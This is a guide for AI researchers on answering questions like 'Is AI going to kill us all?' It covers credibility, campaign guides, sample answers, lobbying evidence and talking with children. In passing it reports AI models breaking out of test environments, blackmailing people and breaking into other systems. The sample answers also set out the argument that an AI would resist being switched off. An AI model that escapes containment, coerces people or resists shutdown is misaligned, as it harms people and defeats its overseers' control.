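An employee who asks for rules on their own employer may gain credibility. In an experiment by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), a convicted criminal was quite persuasive when he argued for stronger courts and unpersuasive when he argued for weaker ones. People trusted him more when he argued against his own interest. The effect would disappear if listeners suspected that the rules would mainly hurt the company's smaller rivals.

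Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, asked 2,856 Americans to read about environmental scientists who endorsed or joined climate protests. They expected this to lower support for oil and gas drilling, but it didn't. An AI researcher who joins a march against AI shouldn't assume that their job title will change the minds of people who read about it.

People may also distrust campaigners, and scientists who often appear on television, simply because they are visible. When South Africans and Germans in *They never appear on TV* were asked what makes a visible scientist trustworthy, some said that such scientists push government agendas, and a few distrusted them because they were visible. People expect a campaigner to sound worried, so a listener learns more when the campaigner concedes a point to the other side, such as that superintelligence may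 still be decades away.

### Admitting mistakes

Scientists seem to worry too much about how admitting an error will affect their reputation. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) asked 281 scientists to imagine that another team had failed to reproduce one of their own findings or someone else's. They expected the failure to damage their own reputation more than it would have damaged their opinion of a colleague, and they thought better of a researcher who admitted being wrong than of one who didn't. These judgments came from scientists, who know how often findings fail, but Koetke and colleagues found that members of the public didn't hold such an admission against researchers either, though it didn't clearly increase trust.

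AI researchers have plenty to admit, including how badly many of them misjudged AI's progress in mathematics. A professor who says "I thought we had decades, and I was badly wrong about the mathematics" tells a listener something about both the field and themselves. The professor should then explain how the mistake changed their estimate of the risk, or why it didn't.

Employees of AI companies often have to answer for mistakes they didn't make, as when models broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026. An engineer who wasn't involved can still say that the company got it wrong. The admission hurts them a little, but it makes their good news easier to believe. For campaigners, the awkward cases are predictions with dates. A campaigner who said in 2023 that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2026 should say plainly that it didn't happen before offering another date.

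## What does a good answer contain?

Most published advice on talking about AI risk comes from campaigners, who want listeners to become worried enough to act. A researcher who only wants to answer a question can use much of this advice, but should leave out the parts meant to persuade.

### What the guides recommend

The Center for AI Safety, which organised the one-sentence statement of 2023, also publishes *How to discuss AI Risks*, a guide to everyday conversations. It recommends starting from shared values, such as wanting technology to work as intended, and replacing jargon with plain phrases like "keeping AIs under human control". It also advises speakers to point to real incidents, admit uncertainty and listen before they talk, and warns that people shut down when a speaker treats them as potential converts.

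ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* also recommends plain language, humility and listening first, but it gives speakers much more to recite, including analogies with nuclear power, bridges and facial recognition, and quotations from company bosses and prize-winning scientists. ControlAI is a campaign group that wants to reach a mass audience. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a popular creator drew 1.6 million.

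In 2025 a safety researcher at Google DeepMind told fellow alumni at a college reunion about four dangers from AI: lost jobs, terrorism, people using AI to seize power, and a rogue AI that kills everyone. The researcher broke the argument for the last danger into separate claims, so listeners could see which to dispute. The researcher put the chance of extinction from AGI at 10% or more, called this a gut feeling, and thought we were probably not doomed. The researcher also gave reasons for hope and for worry: getting an AI to pursue the intended goals may not be very hard, but companies are racing, and nobody can test safety methods on a superintelligence before one exists.

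All three approaches use plain language and admit uncertainty. Only the DeepMind researcher gave a personal estimate, which is the main thing the aunt asked for. The Center for AI Safety suggests saying there is "a good chance" that people won't be able to control very powerful AI, which she could take to mean 20% or 80%. ControlAI suggests quoting other people.

Quotations can mislead even when they are accurate. ControlAI's list of quotations includes Sam Altman's remark that the bad case is "lights out for all of us", which describes how bad the worst outcome would be, not how likely. Altman said it in January 2023, before he became more optimistic in public. The list quotes only people who are worried, so someone who heard all of it would conclude that all experts are worried.

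The analogies need checking too. ControlAI writes that nuclear scientists thought about containment and cooling before any reactor was running. However, the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started beneath the stands of a Chicago football stadium in 1942, had emergency control rods but no radiation shield or cooling system.

Real incidents are better evidence if they illustrate the danger in question. In its guide, the Center for AI Safety mentions deepfake fraud, a chatbot that encouraged a teenager's suicide, and AI systems that blackmailed people despite safety training. Only the blackmail resembles a loss of control. The Center then says the much greater dangers of future systems are "a small step" away, but experts disagree about that step.

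Some campaigners reject the gradual approach. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, from the website of Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that there is probably no time to lead people step by step from familiar problems to superintelligence. It adds that years of warning policymakers about chatbot-aided bioterrorism don't seem to have achieved anything that will prevent the crisis. *So where's this AI thing going?*, an introduction for the public written after Coxon's resignation, takes a middle course that its author describes as "bitter medicine with just a little sugar".

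This dispute is about how to start a conversation. When the aunt asks whether AI will kill us all, she has already raised extinction, so a researcher who starts with bioterrorism or faulty cars is changing the subject.

### Before answering

The most useful first step is to ask "What made you think of it?" An aunt who asks about AI risk may have seen a headline about extinction, or her son may have just lost his job. Her answer takes a few seconds and can keep the researcher from explaining superintelligence to someone who is worried about paying the mortgage. The researcher can also then respond to her own reasons. Responding to people's own reasons seems to be why conversations with a language model changed the minds of people who believed conspiracy theories.

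The Center for AI Safety's second reason for listening is that people's concerns can be "natural entry points" for the speaker's own. It suggests that worries about unemployment are often worries about losing control over one's life, which links them to the disempowerment of humanity. That is sometimes true, but if the aunt is worried about unemployment because her son can't pay his rent, she will notice that the researcher was only waiting to change the subject.

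A speaker at a public lecture can say which question they are answering, since they can't ask everyone what they meant. For example, they might say, "I'll take that as asking whether AI could kill everyone, and I'm happy to talk about jobs afterwards."

### The parts of the answer

A good answer starts with the researcher's own view, because that is what the person asked for. It should name the outcome, give a date and indicate how firm the view is, preferably with a number, since people interpret words like "unlikely" very differently. A researcher who has no number can say so.

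The listener also needs to know that experts disagree, and why. Someone who hears only that one expert puts the risk at 99% and another puts it near zero can do little except pick the expert they like better. If they also hear that one side expects people to keep the ability to switch AI off and the other doesn't, they can start to think about the question themselves.

The researcher usually needs to explain only one way a catastrophe could happen, and it should be the one that accounts for most of their own risk estimate. For loss of control, they might say that a machine can't finish its job if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. For misuse, the example could be a chatbot that helps someone make a virus they couldn't have made alone. If the researcher gives only a number, the listener can worry about it but can't judge whether it makes sense.

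The researcher should separate observations from predictions. For example, models have broken out of test environments, but it is a prediction that a superintelligence would do the same and then kill people. Facts also go out of date. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that the systems of the time couldn't cause humanity to lose control. Lab employees have since described unreleased models that are very hard to contain. Even the Center for AI Safety's list of hopeful developments includes tests by the US AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed in 2025, dropping the word "safety".

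A good answer also mentions the researcher's employer and financial interests, since the aunt would want to know about them. Hubinger's warning came weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, and Axios reports that many people saw the warning as either a communications disaster or deliberate marketing through fear. An ordinary employee can't prevent that suspicion but can at least mention their own shares before someone else does.

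Finally, the researcher can suggest something the person could do, and should make the suggestion easy to ignore. Frightening messages seem to work better when they include a remedy, but the researcher should also be honest about how little one person can achieve.

Few people can fit all of this into a short answer without sounding scripted. The researcher's own view and the disagreement among researchers matter most, and the rest can wait until the listener asks for more.

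### Five sample answers

The answers below respond to the question "Is AI going to kill us all?" The numbers and jobs in them are examples for researchers to replace with their own.

A university researcher who thinks catastrophe is likely could say:

> "I think it probably will, and I wish I had a nicer answer. I'd say 60% by 2050, which most people in my field would call too high. Companies are trying to build machines that can outthink us, and nobody knows how to make sure such a machine's goals match ours. It's a fact that models have already broken out of test environments, but it's only my judgement that a much smarter one would kill us. I work at a university and get grants to study this. I'd like governments to stop the race."

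Someone whose estimate is about 10% should make clear that they expect people to survive:

> "It probably won't happen, but I can't rule it out. I'd guess there's about a 10% chance by 2050, and it could easily be 2% or 30%. Say a company builds an AI much cleverer than us and gives it a job. It can't do the job if we switch it off, so it has a reason to stop us. Some of my colleagues think we'd always manage to switch it off, and they may be right. I teach at a university and don't own any AI shares. I want outside safety tests before anyone builds much stronger systems."

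A researcher who thinks catastrophe very unlikely can be just as direct:

> "I really doubt it. I'd say one in a thousand this century, though plenty of people in my field would go much higher. AI needs people to run the power stations and make the chips, and I think we'd notice trouble and stop it long before that changed. My colleagues dispute that last part. I worry more about someone using AI to make a plague. I do some paid consulting for an AI company, which could bias me. I still want strict safety rules."

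Many people who work on AI have never studied the question. They may feel that they ought to have an opinion, but the listener is better off knowing that they don't:

> "I don't know. I build software that reads X-rays, and that doesn't make me an expert on whether AI could get out of control. The people who study it disagree. In a big survey of AI researchers, the typical answer was 5 or 10%, depending on the question, but some serious people say almost zero and others say it's nearly certain. Nobody can check those numbers yet. I'm not very worried, but I haven't looked into it much. I could find you a good article from each side."

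An employee of a frontier lab who knows confidential things could say:

> "I work for one of the companies building AI, and I own shares in it, so I may be biased. I also can't talk about models we haven't released. Taking everything I know into account, I think there's about a 15% chance that AI kills everyone in the next twenty years. Some people on my team think that's far too gloomy. You don't need any secrets to see the problem. Companies have said publicly that their models broke out of test environments, and nobody has shown how to control a model that's much smarter than us."

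A researcher's estimate of the risk should reflect everything they know, including what they can't discuss. If they have seen alarming test results but give the 5% estimate they would have given without seeing them, they mislead the listener. They should also mention that some of their work is confidential every time they are asked, in the same tone, whether the news is good or bad. If they talk freely when the news is good and say "I can't discuss that" only when it is bad, listeners can infer the bad news from the refusal.

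### Two poor answers

The first poor answer is common and kindly meant:

> "Ha, no, don't worry. It's basically fancy autocomplete, and we can always unplug it. There are some very clever people working on this."

The listener doesn't learn how likely the speaker thinks a catastrophe is, or that anyone in the field disagrees. "Fancy autocomplete" describes how a language model produces text, but that doesn't settle what it can do, since models that work this way have broken into another company's systems. Many experts doubt that we can always unplug AI, and some of the clever people working on it are frightened. A sceptic who sincerely believes every word should give a reason, as in the third sample.

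The second poor answer comes from the opposite direction:

> "Even the people building it admit there's a 10% chance it'll kill us all. The head of OpenAI said it could be lights out for everyone. Would you get on a plane with those odds? There's a bill in Congress right now, and you need to ring your senator tonight."

This presents one man's estimate as an admission by the whole industry and leaves out how old Altman's remark is. It doesn't explain how AI could kill anyone, and the speaker never says what they think. It also asks the aunt to support a bill before she has had a chance to understand the problem or the bill.

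### "Will my children be all right?"

Shammas (2026), in *Parents confront a new fear*, describes how Molly Kinder saw the warnings of September 2026 on her phone, a block from the school where she had just hugged her four-year-old goodbye. Kinder runs an organisation that studies AI's effects on jobs and already knew a lot about the technology, but she told Shammas that she "immediately reacted to it as a mother".

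A parent who asks this question probably doesn't want another probability. The researcher with the 10% estimate could say, "I think so. I can't promise it, and I sometimes worry about my own children. But I'm saving for their education, because I expect them to grow up." The sceptic could say, "I'm almost certain AI won't kill them. I'd pay more attention to what they're telling their chatbot."

If a parent asks whether their children will be all right, a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 60% can't honestly say "I think so". They might say, "I don't know, and I'm scared for mine too. It isn't certain, though, and I still want them to have a good childhood and learn things they can use."

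Parents with very uncertain forecasts can still plan. *Raising children on the eve of AI* is by a parent who expects AI to change how people work within their children's lifetimes, but doesn't want to be "a crackpot" who fails to prepare them for a fairly normal future. It points out that it would have been premature in 1750 to stop teaching children to make shoes, even though factories were coming, and that many religious groups have wrongly expected the world to end.

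### "When?"

The question of when a catastrophe could happen usually combines two others, when someone might build a superintelligence and how soon afterwards things could go wrong. A researcher can answer both briefly: "Nobody knows. I think someone could build a machine smarter than us in the next five to fifteen years, but it might take until 2060. If it goes badly wrong, I expect that to happen within a few years of building it. I'd shorten these estimates if AI began to do most AI research without people."

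The listener learns from the last sentence what to watch for. It is sensible to be modest about dates, because experts have been badly wrong in both directions. The DeepMind researcher who spoke at the reunion had a PhD adviser who thought AGI was centuries away.

Giving a single year is risky, even with a caveat. A listener who hears "maybe 2030, but I'm very unsure" may remember only 2030, so it is better to give the range first.

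### "What should I do?"

Two days after Coxon's warning, an arts reporter in a group chat asked the technology journalist Emily Forlini for her thoughts on "the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it". Forlini (2026) complains in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon hadn't given her anything to tell her friend. Coxon appealed mainly to other lab researchers and proposed no new law. Other people suggested calling legislators.

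There is some good evidence that contacting legislators works, at least in state politics. *Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2014) reports an experiment in Michigan in which randomly chosen state legislators received phone calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. Compared with a control group, the calls raised the probability that a legislator supported the bill by about 12 percentage points. An earlier experiment by Bergan, using emails in New Hampshire, found an effect of 20 points, according to *Writing your representatives*, a review of the evidence on such campaigns.

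| Legislature | People per member of the lower house | Messages to each legislator in the trial | Change in support for the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | about 3,000 | about 3 emails | +20 points |
| Michigan | about 90,000 | 22, 33 or 65 calls planned | +12 points |
| US House of Representatives | about 760,000 | neither trial covered Congress | unknown |

More calls didn't seem to help. Michigan legislators assigned 65 calls were swayed slightly less than those assigned 22 or 33, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Bergan (2015) writes in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* that the effect didn't depend on the legislator's party or how safe their seat was.

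These results probably exaggerate what the aunt could achieve in Congress. Each trial covered only one bill, and there was little other campaigning on the Michigan bill, so the calls may have been most of what legislators heard about it. Members of Congress were already receiving 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013, and they hear about AI from companies with a lot to lose. Contact may still affect what they think voters want. *How constituent contact matters in the U.S. Congress* (Miler, 2013) draws on interviews with more than 80 House members and senior staff about how hearing from constituents shapes their view of the district.

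*Writing your representatives* extrapolates from the state results to Congress and estimates that 19,000 messages would have a 1% chance of changing the outcome of a vote, or about one chance in 1.9 million for each message. A message may still be worth the ten minutes it takes to write. If a law lowered the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save eight million lives on average, so each message would save about four on average. But the chance of changing the vote and the effect of the law are both guesses, and a message would do harm if the law made things worse.

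State legislators may be a better choice to write to than members of Congress. They hear from fewer people, the experiments were about them, and none of the three main federal proposals would override stronger state laws. Bergan warns that policymakers tend to discount opinions they disagree with, and recommends citing good evidence. A letter should name a bill, give a reason, and mention that the writer lives in the district.

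A researcher could say all this to the aunt: "There's not much you can do on your own. If you feel strongly, you could write to your state representative about a particular bill. There's decent evidence that a few dozen calls can shift votes at that level, though nobody really knows about Congress. You could also agree on a password with the family, in case someone rings you with a fake version of my voice." The password won't reduce the risk of extinction, and the researcher shouldn't suggest that it will, but it is something she can set up that evening to guard against voice-cloning fraud.

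### Answering and recruiting

An answer succeeds when the listener understands what the researcher thinks and why, even if she disagrees and does nothing. Recruiting her, which succeeds only if she joins in, is also legitimate, but she should know whether the researcher is trying to answer her question or recruit her.

ControlAI's guide recommends replying to sceptics by "bridging", which means acknowledging the other person's point, linking it to the core message and then delivering that message. In the guide's example, someone doubts that the risk is real, and the speaker replies that the people who know the technology best are worried, then quotes them. Their worry is relevant evidence, but citing it doesn't address whatever made the person doubtful. If a person doubts that software could have goals, the researcher should talk about goals and tell them if they have found a weak point.

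Even the milder guides mix informing people with managing how they feel. The Center for AI Safety's *How to Talk About AI Safety* recommends "reassurance paired with concrete action" because it makes the topic "feel solvable". A speaker who believes the problem is solvable can follow this advice honestly, but one who doesn't would be choosing words for their effect.

Researchers can test themselves by asking whether they would offer the same help if the person asking reached the opposite conclusion. A worried researcher who tells her how to write in favour of the MONITOR Act should be willing to tell her how to write against it. The same goes for a sceptical employee who explains why regulation would hurt start-ups. If the researcher does want her support, they can finish answering and then say, "I'm also involved in a campaign about this, if you'd like to hear about it," which leaves her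 free to decline.

### Children and people in distress

A child who asks whether AI will kill everyone needs a shorter answer without percentages. Advice about other frightening subjects suggests the answer should still be honest. In GBH's *In a tsunami of bad news, here's how to talk to kids* (2025), the adviser tells parents to get their own anxiety under control first, but to be truthful if their children ask whether they are scared. Thriving Kids' *How to Talk to Kids About Scary Topics*, a podcast with a psychologist from the Child Mind Institute, also stresses being honest, taking the child's feelings seriously, and keeping the conversation open. Parents who handle the first conversation badly can return to the subject later.

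ParentMap's *My Daughter Is Scared of the Future. So Am I* (2026) answers a parent who doesn't want to tell their worried 12-year-old daughter that everything is fine, or to "follow her into the dark". A researcher could tell a child of that age, "Some people who work on AI worry about that, and some think it won't happen. I think it probably won't. It's a job for grown-ups, and you don't have to fix it. What did you hear about it?" A researcher who thinks catastrophe is likely should leave out "I think it probably won't" and could say instead, "I worry about it sometimes, and that's why I work on it."

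Leaving out the 60% figure isn't deceptive when talking to a small child, who mostly wants to know whether the adults are looking after things. A 16-year-old who asks for the number is entitled to it. With someone else's child, it is best to talk to the parents first.

Adults in distress may not want information either. Coleman (2026), in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, reports that therapists are seeing more people with fears about AI. One therapist in Silicon Valley now routinely discusses these fears, including with clients outside the technology industry. A few therapists' experiences can't show how common this is, but a researcher who often talks about the subject will probably meet someone who has stopped sleeping because of it.

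If the person asking is distressed, the researcher can ask, "Do you want to know what I think, or would you rather just talk?" If they want the researcher's estimate, the researcher should give it honestly and slowly, and leave them time to respond. If they keep asking the same question after a clear answer, another argument about superintelligence is unlikely to help, and the researcher could suggest a doctor or a therapist. If they talk about harming themselves, the researcher should stop discussing AI, stay with them and help them reach a crisis line, which in the United States is 988.
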